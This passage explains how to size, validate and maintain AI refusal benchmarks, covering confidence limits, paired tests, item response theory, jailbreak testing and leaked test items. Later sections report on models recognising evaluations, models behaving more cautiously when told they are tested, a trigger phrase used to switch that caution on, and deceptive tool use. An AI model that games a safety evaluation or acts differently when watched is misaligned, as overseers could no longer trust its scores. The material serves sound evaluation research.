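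A model that fails to refuse 3% of harmful requests would still refuse 100 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An evaluator who sees no failures in 100 requests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. (The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because that interval allows for error on both sides.) As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of requests, so a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 items would put the failure rate below about 0.6% if the items were independent.

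To get the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 refusals in a row. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would still fail at least once in 78% of tests of that length. A realistic plan therefore uses a longer list and allows for a few failures.

**Two models.** Suppose A refuses 90 of 100 requests and B refuses 95. If each model had its own random sample of requests, the evaluator would divide the gap by its standard error:

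$$z = \frac{0.95 - 0.90}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100} + \dfrac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}}} \approx 1.35$$

Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. That is above the conventional threshold of 5%, which requires a *z* of 1.96, so the evaluator can't rule out chance.

Nor would it mean much if the test came out the other way. If the true rates are 90% and 95%, two samples of 100 have only about a 27% chance of producing a significant difference. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be about 7 points or more, so anyone who reported only significant gaps would exaggerate a true gap of 5. For 80% power, the usual target, each model needs

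$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2} \approx 430$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gap would make the required number of requests about four times as large, because the gap is squared and the other terms change only slightly.

### Giving both models the same requests

Evaluators normally give both models the same list, which allows a more sensitive comparison. This table shows one way A could refuse 90 requests and B 95.

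| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 88 | 2 |
| A complies | 7 | 3 |

The 88 requests that both models refuse and the three that neither refuses contain no information about which is safer. Everything depends on the other nine, of which B refuses seven and A two. McNemar's test asks whether that split is more lopsided than chance would produce. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and nine tosses split 7 to 2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. For larger counts, an approximation is enough:

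$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

With *b* = 7 and *c* = 2, this gives 1.67, compared with 1.35 when the samples are separate. The gap still isn't significant, but it stands out more because the test ignores differences in difficulty that affect both models equally. For the same reason, the paired test needs fewer items. If *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree and δ is the gap between their refusal rates, then

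$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

With *d* = 9% and δ = 5 points, about 280 shared requests give 80% power, a third fewer than the 430 per model needed with separate samples. The reduction depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If B fails only on requests where A also fails, they disagree on 5% of requests and about 160 are enough. If they never fail on the same request, they disagree on 15% and the comparison needs about 470, so pairing would not help. A pilot or published item-level results can provide an estimate of *d*.

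Across 40 comparisons of open-weight models on general capability tests, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Several common sample-size calculators handle only separate samples, and Kotawala warns about multiplying their output by one minus the correlation between the models' results to account for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried, this shortcut gives about half the required number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

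*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) solves the sample-size formula for the smallest gap that a test of a given length will detect 80% of the time. The paper adds that smaller gaps can still be detected, but are missed more often than found. The table applies this calculation to refusal lists.

| Shared items | Models disagree on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
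| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

The first entry is "none" because the formula gives 6.3 points, and two models that disagree on only 5% of items can't differ by more than 5 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for systems that direct users' requests, faces a similar limit. Its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 test items. At the paper's stricter 1% threshold, a gap must be 3.6 points to be reliably detectable, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

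On very short lists, under the coin-toss version of the test, two models must disagree on at least six items to differ significantly at the 5% level. Five disagreements that all favor the same model would occur by chance 6% of the time, and six would occur 3% of the time. On the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests, a model with a perfect score can therefore be distinguished only from models that pass 94 or fewer. The leading models all score between 92 and 100 there, so most of the differences between them are too small to establish with this list.

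McNemar's test needs pass-or-fail results. For scores with a middle value, such as AIR-Bench's 0.5 for an ambiguous response, Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap. The evaluator redraws the items at random many times, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gap each time, and checks whether the middle 95% of the results includes zero. This worked well in Kotawala's simulations with 500 items. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 items or fewer, bootstrap intervals are too narrow and a Bayesian paired analysis performs better.

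Comparing every pair on a six-model leaderboard takes 15 tests. If all six models were equally safe and each test used the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be well above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 15 tests, this raises the required number of requests by a factor of about 1.8, from 280 to about 510.

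An evaluator can also find a false difference by checking the result repeatedly and stopping as soon as it becomes significant. Special tests remain valid under repeated checking, but they require stronger evidence. In Kotawala's main example, the stricter test needed about 2.15 times as many items as a single test with its length fixed in advance.

Even long tests fail to reliably separate some models that rank next to each other. Kotawala checked whether MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, was long enough to have 80% power for each observed gap between adjacent models in the top ten. It was too short for four of the nine gaps. This standard is stricter than ordinary significance, so a gap that fails it may still be real. Among the 40 comparisons on other tests, none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the standard, and all 23 gaps above 5 points did.

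### What near-duplicates cost

All these calculations assume that each request adds independent evidence. When requests come in groups of similar items, the evaluator can estimate how many independent requests the list is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

Here *m* is the average group size and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. The denominator is called the design effect. AdvBench's 520 items fall into 58 groups of about nine. If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the design effect is about 5 and the list provides about as much information as 104 independent requests. A refusal rate of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 under the usual formula.

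The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The list would be equivalent to about 174 independent requests if the correlation were 0.25, and to 58 if it were 1. Groups of unequal size reduce the effective number further, because the largest groups contribute the most repetition.

Real data can show clustering this strong. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times as large, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. Someone who translates a request list into ten languages should expect a similar loss of precision. The adjustment is unreliable with few groups, and in Bowyer and colleagues'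 small simulations, only a Bayesian model of the groups produced wide enough intervals.

Comparing two models takes more requests when the gap between them varies from group to group. Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups and found that the correlation within subjects was usually tiny, with a median of 0.001. But the models ranked fourth and fifth differed mainly in certain subjects, and their correlation was 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, even that raised the number of questions needed to establish their 6.6-point gap from 432 to 13,621.

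Whether harm categories should count as groups in this way depends on the claim. If a bank cares about only four kinds of fraud and tests all four, the choice of categories adds no chance error. But a developer who uses ten categories to represent all harmful requests has a small sample of categories, and a different ten could have given a different result.

### Reliability and length

The same question looks different when the aim is to rank a whole group of models. Reliability is then the share of the variation in their scores that reflects lasting differences between the models instead of chance. If it is 0.90 and an evaluator tests the models on a second, equivalent list, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.90. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts what happens when the list becomes *k* times as long:

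$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

Cutting 100 items to 25 makes *k* 0.25, and a reliability of 0.90 falls to 0.225/0.325, or about 0.69. Raising the reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 would take a total of about 211 items. The formula assumes that the items removed or added are like the rest, as they would be if the evaluator picked them at random.

Reliability depends on both the list and the group of models being compared. Suppose chance moves each model's score by about 3 points, and the models' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 9 points. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, 81/(81 + 9), or 0.90. Now suppose a buyer has narrowed the field to models whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points. For this group, the same list has a reliability of 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, so most of the variation the buyer sees is due to chance. A published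 reliability from a wide range of models therefore doesn't show how well the list ranks the best few.

### Choosing the items for a shorter test

A short test may be more reliable than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts if the evaluator uses item response theory to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, then keeps the most informative items. The test can be static, with the same items for every model, or adaptive, with items chosen for each model during the test.

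To build a static test, the evaluator first runs the full list on a few dozen models and calibrates the items. Spagliardi and colleagues then discard items on which the models' results barely vary. Their most successful method based on item response theory adds one item at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the total standard error of the calibration models' ability estimates. Simply taking the items with the most total information might produce a list that measures models of average ability well but very safe ones badly. A variant spreads out the difficulty by drawing items in turn from four difficulty bands. Finally, the evaluator tests the short list on models that were not used to choose it.

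An adaptive test needs the same calibration but starts by guessing the new model's ability, usually as 0, the average. The software picks the item that provides the most information at that ability, sends it, and has the judge mark the response. It then updates the estimate and uses it to pick the next item.

Suppose the first item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the model responds safely. With a standard normal prior, the estimate rises to about 0.52. The next item should be a little harder, so suppose its difficulty is 0.5 and its discrimination is the same. If the model fails it, the estimate falls to about 0.16. The steps generally shrink as responses accumulate. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

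Adaptive tests avoid items that are far too easy or hard for the model. But different models then face different items, so McNemar's test no longer applies, and comparisons depend on the calibration being right for every model. A mistaken verdict also affects the result more when there are only ten verdicts. Neither method keeps a balance of harm categories unless the evaluator adds a rule for it. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest both mainly for lists that people will run many times, since calibration takes more work than a single full evaluation.

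### How well short tests match long ones

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a static 25-item test for each of the three factors they had found across eight benchmarks. They chose the items using three-quarters of the models and measured how well the tests ranked the remaining models. They compared the tests with random sets of 25 items drawn from the same benchmarks in the same proportions.

| Factor | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
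|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Careful selection helped a lot for truthfulness but only slightly for the two factors closest to refusal. For refusal strictness, it also reduced the typical error in predicting the full score from 6.2 to 4.7 points.

Rankings from about ten adaptive items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. These items predicted the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This advantage shrank to 4% to 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items, random selection predicted the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing was more useful for a combined score across all eight, where 25 adaptive items ranked models as well as 75 to 100 random ones.

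Spagliardi and colleagues' study of how far a list can shrink, discussed earlier, also included random subsets. The table gives the rank correlation with the full list at the length where adaptive selection first reached 0.90.

| List | Items used | Adaptive | Static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
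| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On HarmBench, 17 random items did at least as well as 17 chosen ones. This seems to be because the models' scores are far apart, so almost any sample of items separates a model that refuses 40% of requests from one that refuses 98%. Spagliardi and colleagues instead suggest that the list is easy to shorten because the models vary little on it, but a small spread would normally make a ranking harder to reproduce. On the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, random selection did better than the adaptive method at longer lengths, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000.

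Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported that adaptive selection predicted HarmBench scores better than random items did, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues compared rankings. The two studies also used different models, judges and selections of HarmBench items. These differences may explain why they appear to disagree about whether adaptive selection helps on HarmBench. Both found that the advantage over random items usually disappears as tests get longer, so someone who can run 50 to 100 requests may gain little from calibration.

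A short test that ranks models well may still estimate each model's refusal rate poorly. If a model refuses 67% of 17 random HarmBench items, the margin of error is about 22 points. If it refuses all 17, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. Short tests are useful for ranking many models, but their results can't replace a refusal rate in a safety report.

### Close rivals under a high correlation

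Ten models can all swap places with a neighbor and still have a rank correlation of 0.94, as noted earlier. The reason lies in the formula for Spearman's version, which both studies use and which depends on the squared distance between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Squaring gives large changes in rank far more weight than small ones, and swapping neighbors has even less effect in a larger group. With 80 models, the same swaps would leave the correlation at 0.999.

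In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models from their internal activity alone and compared the scores with how often the models complied with harmful requests. The rank correlation was 0.851, but the two rankings ordered 26 of the 153 pairs of models, or 17%, differently.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, examined this problem on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted pairs of models by how far apart they were on the full test, then measured how often a short version put each pair in the right order. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten questions was right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 500 questions, several methods, including random selection, were right over 90% of the time.

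They also looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40%. With 25 questions, no method could reliably order the 51% of pairs that were within 5 points of each other. Models in the middle of a ranking were the hardest to rank because they have close rivals on both sides. Across the tests, ordering similar models usually took about 250 questions, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialized methods.

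These numbers are lower than the power calculations above would suggest because Yauney and colleagues set an easier target, which was to rank models correctly 80% of the time without having to rule out chance. On 100 shared requests, model B from the opening example would score better than A about 94% of the time, but its lead would be statistically significant in only about 40% of tests. The 94% figure matters to someone who must choose a model today and can accept a mistake, and the 40% figure matters to someone who wants to publish the claim that B is safer.

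First place can be especially unstable. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 wordings of a task's instructions rather than models, but the statistical problem is the same. For the model Phi-3 Mini on school mathematics problems, rankings from different random samples of 200 questions had an average correlation of 0.91, yet pairs of samples agreed on the best wording only 20% of the time. That percentage is rough because the study used just five samples per setting, but the best wording changed frequently for all three models tested.

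A short test that matches the full list also has the full list's flaws, and choosing items by discrimination can make those flaws worse. Harmless questions included by mistake can have high discrimination, as explained earlier, so they may take up a larger share of the short test than of the long one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that a reduced test does not show that the full benchmark predicts safety in deployment. The short test needs the same kinds of validity checks as the long one.

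### From the decision to the length

The table gives approximate list lengths for common decisions. It assumes distinct requests, an accurate judge and one response per item, and it uses the 5% threshold and 80% power wherever the evaluator has to establish a difference. It also assumes disagreement on 9% of requests when comparing models at 90% and 95%, and on 4% when comparing models at 96% and 98%. If the list contains near-duplicates, the evaluator should multiply the length by the design effect, which could be about 5 for a list as repetitive as AdvBench.

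| Decision | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Put a wide range of models in rough order | 20 to 50 |
| Pick the safer of two models (90% and 95%) when a mistake is cheap | 50, shared |
| Estimate a refusal rate near 90% to within 6 points | 100 |
| Estimate it to within 3 points | 385 |
| Estimate it to within 10 points in each of ten categories | 350, or 35 per category |
| Establish that a model at 95% is safer than one at 90% | 280 shared, or 430 for each model separately |
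| Establish gaps of that size among six models, testing all 15 pairs | 510, shared |
| Establish that a model at 98% is safer than one at 96% | 790, shared |
| Show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time | 299, with no failures |
| Show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995, with no failures |

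## Checking the score against outside evidence as models change

Adding more requests of the same kind makes the score more precise, but it can't show that the score measures refusal robustness. That takes evidence from outside the list. Convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of refusal robustness. Discriminant evidence shows that it doesn't simply track something else, such as general capability. Predictive evidence shows that it predicts how a model will respond to new requests and in real use. The evaluator should decide in advance which results would count against the list, because almost any correlation can look encouraging afterwards.

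### Agreement with other measures

To collect convergent evidence, an evaluator picks a second test of harmful compliance, with different authors, a different format and a different judge, and runs both on 20 or more models from several developers. Chance affects both scores, so even two tests of the same attribute won't agree perfectly. The highest correlation to expect is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

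where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the ceiling is 0.85. A correlation far below the ceiling, or no higher than the list's correlation with an unrelated test, would count against the list.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely, with a correlation of 0.89 between their ability estimates. But both send written requests and use a language model as judge, so the shared format may account for some of the agreement. A harder test is whether a measure with a different format ranks models the same way.

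Wang, Han and colleagues report such a comparison in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), an audit of four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. One benchmark, AgentHarm, gives a model 44 harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task it completes. They compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test that presents 50 forbidden requests, each under three published attacks. To control for knowledge, they ranked the models on both tests and on two knowledge exams, removed the part of each safety ranking that the exams predicted, and correlated what was left.

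The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. For 19 unrelated models, the textbook formula would give roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The published interval is wider because Wang and colleagues resampled developers instead of single models, and the models come from only eight developers.

The two tests would agree to some extent anyway, because both score compliance with harmful requests and use judges from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues therefore call the result convergent evidence, not evidence of general safety. The result also leaves out two models that could not complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks. If both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90.

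The same audit shows that correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. Across seven models, AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with a measure of how well models recognize harmless behavior, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Independence from general capability

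For discriminant evidence, the evaluator gives the same models a general knowledge exam. Some correlation between the exam scores and the list's scores is reasonable, because a model needs some understanding to recognize subtle harm. The list fails this check if exam scores predict its scores about as well as scores on another refusal list do.

The jailbreak test in the audit passes so far. Its correlation with knowledge was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 after Wang and colleagues added 20 more, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers with at least three models each, the developer's identity accounted for over half the variation in jailbreak ranks after controlling for knowledge, as one would expect if the scores depend mainly on safety training.

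Wang and colleagues found no significant link between AgentHarm scores and success at ordinary tasks after controlling for knowledge, but a weak correlation in a small group does not establish that the two are independent. The interval ran from −0.79 to 0.23, and they calculate that the comparison had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.62 or more.

Low capability can also inflate a model's safety score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The model it scored as safest, Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the weakest on a graduate-level science exam. The score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts, so evaluators should report the two separately.

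A quick extra check is to calculate the score of a program that ignores its input. In R-Judge, another benchmark in the audit, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's official metric, higher than five of the 21 models. A list of only harmful requests similarly rewards a model for refusing everything.

### New languages and new requests

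Zhang and colleagues sent the same MultiJail requests to models in ten languages, which tests whether a refusal score in one language holds in others. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 from xAI's Grok family, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, as researchers had expected. An English list would therefore overstate some models' failures in other languages and understate others', so no single correction would work for every model.

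On a second multilingual list, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most often in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The general finding that English can be the weakest language held up better than the findings about particular models.

Some information did carry over between languages. When Zhang and colleagues hid all the results for one language, their IRT model still ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. That figure measures only how well the model orders responses, so the predicted failure rate could still be wrong. An evaluator could use an English calibration to guess which requests will get unsafe responses in Thai, but would still have to run them in Thai to report a refusal rate.

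To test whether a score carries over to new requests, a second team can write 200 items from the blueprint used for the original list, without seeing that list. If a model refuses 98% of 200 old items and 90% of the new ones, the gap is 3.4 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. The new items might simply be harder, so the evaluator should also test models released before the old list became public. If those models score about the same on both sets, the newer model has probably learned the old items.

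### Plain requests and deliberate pressure

Many published scores come from plain requests, so they measure only how a model responds to someone who doesn't try to disguise a request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), a report for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how the results change under attack. Each of eight open-weight models received the same 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, both plainly and under attack.

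The benchmark sorts attacks into eight categories and uses 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. Maple and colleagues dropped one attack from the analysis because their judge could not score it properly, so the results cover 11 attacks in seven categories. All of them use a single text message. The benchmark does not test longer conversations, images, agents or attackers who adapt to the model's responses. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it uses.

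Unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. The table shows six of the hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

The models looked safest on violent crime when the requests were plain, with three unsafe responses out of 192. Under attack, their rate of unsafe responses on violent crime was close to the rates for other hazards. Across all 11 hazards, the rank correlation between the plain and attacked rates was only about 0.5, so plain requests would have been a poor guide for a developer deciding which hazards needed no further work.

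The effect also varied by model. Unsafe responses rose by an average of about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies almost no average change for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses with the attacks than without them. These models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack. An evaluator could check the last possibility by applying the same attacks to harmless requests.

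The rate of unsafe responses also varied with the class of attack. It averaged 35.7% for role-play and templates and 32.8% for wrappers and schemas, but between 12.0% and 14.9% for four other categories. Testing with one attack is therefore a poor substitute for testing with several. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, half of the models refused every request under one well-known attack, but none had a perfect score across three attacks.

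The exact rates in the MLCommons report are doubtful. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, with one person labeling most of the responses, and found that it marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. If that error rate held for the whole benchmark, no measured rate could be much below 37.9%, yet the overall rates are 11.1% and 18.7%. The error rate must come from a harder mix of responses than the benchmark as a whole, so nobody can use it to correct the published figures.

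A score from plain requests supports claims only about plain requests. Any claim about robustness to attackers needs a second run with several classes of attack, and good results there still apply only to known attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark samples a declared distribution, whereas red teams search for failures and change what they try as they learn.

### Red teams and real use

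There is little published evidence that list scores predict failures in real use. No study appears to have checked whether models that score higher on a list such as HarmBench fail less often after release, or whether red teams find fewer problems with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior.

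The closest test comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used a curated set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The other used recent real conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next response.

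For types of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the curated prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, about as well as a coin toss, while replayed traffic predicted it 92% of the time. The number of cases was probably small, since 7 and 12 correct out of 13 would round to those percentages. The curated prompts also differ from an ordinary request list because OpenAI chose ones that earlier models had failed on, which may favor newer models whatever their real failure rates.

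For GPT-5.4, replaying traffic predicted failure rates no more accurately on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. One kind of deceptive tool use turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Replaying traffic also misses rare events, as any sample of traffic does, and OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks.

A developer can run the same kind of check on a request list. Before releasing a model, the developer records whether the list predicts more or fewer failures in each category than the previous model had. After release, the same judge scores a sample of real traffic. If the list's predictions are no more accurate than a coin toss or an assumption of no change, the developer should stop citing the list as evidence about everyday use.

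Outside evaluators have no access to private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models. The correlation between the models' rankings by WildChat failure rate and by real-world failure rate averaged 0.57 across categories of failure. Predictions were far worse for agent-related failures, which WildChat's short conversations from 2023 and 2024 rarely involve.

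Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat and Petri, an automated red-teaming tool from Anthropic, ranked 11 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. They suggest that common, minor failures may drive both rankings, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about severe ones. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for a refusal list. The comparison would require several models with a range of list scores and an independent red team that spends the same number of hours on each. If the team breaks the high-scoring models as quickly as the others, the list is not measuring resistance to determined people.

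### How a list wears out

A list that predicts well when it is new can stop doing so if developers train their models on its public items, either deliberately or because the items appear in text collected from the web. The models may then refuse those items without becoming more robust elsewhere. Maple and colleagues argue that open requests and open judges both make this more likely, but they do not measure how much it has raised scores. Their benchmark is partly exposed because its 264 requests come from a public practice set. If a developer had trained on that set, the model's results would improve more on plain requests than on attacked ones, and the model would look unusually fragile.

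Models may also recognize a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of evaluations as evaluations, along with 5.4% of real conversations. The evaluations covered scheming, coding, mathematics and other areas, but did not include a refusal list. A blunt one-line request for help with a crime is probably easy to recognize as a test too, but this is untested.

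OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, although a model can recognize a test without behaving differently. On a refusal list, this awareness would probably make the model more cautious and its score too high. An evaluator can check for this by placing the same harmful requests in realistic conversations. A large drop in refusals would be evidence that the list's score is too high, although a realistic setting can also make the harm harder to recognize.

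Finally, item parameters drift, since new training methods such as safe completions can change which requests are hard.

**Unusual response patterns.** Item response theory offers a check on individual models called person-fit. It asks how probable a model's whole pattern of responses is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. A common version is

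$$l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\mathrm{SD}(\ell)}$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the model's responses, and the other terms are the mean and standard deviation expected at its ability. Large negative values are suspicious.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench items by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold so that it would falsely flag 10% of ordinary models. The person-fit check flagged 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest harm category, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged only 35% of runs with extra caution on every item, because those models looked like ordinary strict ones. Comparing a new 40-item ability estimate with the model's earlier one caught 84% of these uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught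 94% to 97% of runs across the three kinds.

With a 10% false-alarm rate, a flag is weak evidence when manipulation is rare. If 5 models in 100 are manipulating their scores and person-fit catches 90% of them, it will flag four or five of them and about ten of the other 95. A model that is strict about weapons and lax about fraud could also look suspicious without manipulation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed an instruction, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch. A flag is best treated as a reason to retest the model on new items.

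### Linking old and new versions

The most direct protection is to hold some items back. The list's creators write all the items together and randomly assign half to a public set and half to a private one, so the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. If a model then refuses 97% of 300 public items and 91% of 300 private ones, the gap is about three times its standard error, and the most likely explanation is exposure to the public items.

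Private items also become less useful over time, because every test of a hosted commercial model sends them to its developer. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly to keep control of their prompts. The usual solution is to rotate the private items, replacing some of them in each version and publishing the retired ones.

Rotation makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Under attack, unsafe responses rose by an average of 19.8 points in MLCommons' version 0.5 and 7.6 points in version 1.0. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise as an improvement in safety.

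Anchor items solve part of this problem. They appear unchanged in both versions, so the analyst can use them to put both calibrations on one scale. Under the Rasch model, the analyst adds the same shift to every new ability and difficulty:

$$\text{shift} = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - \bar{b}_{\text{new}}$$

The two terms are the anchors' average difficulties in the old and new calibrations. In this invented example, the newer models are safer overall, so most anchors look easier than before.

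| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The first four anchors agree on a shift of 0.8. The fifth has become harder relative to the others, which is differential item functioning between old and new models. Including it would reduce the shift to 0.58 and make every new model look 0.22 units less safe. The analyst should drop it as an anchor and find out what changed. Training on the anchors would make them look too easy, which would make the shift too large and every new model appear safer than it is, so anchors need more protection than any other items.

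Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to link languages. They set aside requests that almost every or almost no configuration passed, then chose as anchors the 40 whose behavior differed least between English and the other languages. They also allowed each anchor to vary slightly between languages. A list maintainer could choose anchors to link versions in the same way.

Even with good anchors, the analyst has to re-estimate the other items on current models, ideally with some older models in the group. Including older models isn't always possible, because hosted models can become unavailable, as two of the ten models selected for the MLCommons benchmark did before testing finished. If the judge has changed, the new judge should also rescore the stored responses from the old version. Otherwise, a switch to a stricter judge will look like a decline in safety.

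### Secrecy and reproducibility

Held-out items only work if they stay secret, but secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to find mistakes. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, error rates and overall results for each model. It withholds the attacked requests, the judge's instructions and each model's results by hazard, but lets authorized auditors see the full records. JailbreakBench publishes its requests, attacks and judge so that anyone can repeat the test.

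Secret and open lists both have drawbacks. Readers can't settle why MLCommons' published error rates don't fit its results, because they don't have the responses and labels. With an open list, anyone could settle such a question in an afternoon, but nobody could be sure that a model released a year later hadn't been trained on the items. The case for secrecy is much stronger for attack prompts, which are dangerous in themselves, than for plain requests, which mostly are not.

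For plain requests, delaying publication gives most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness. The evaluator keeps the current items private, lets an independent group rerun the test, and publishes the items, responses and verdicts once the items are retired. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the private files on the day of the test would let readers confirm later that nobody had altered them. The anchors have to stay private for longer, so outsiders will find the link between versions hardest to check.
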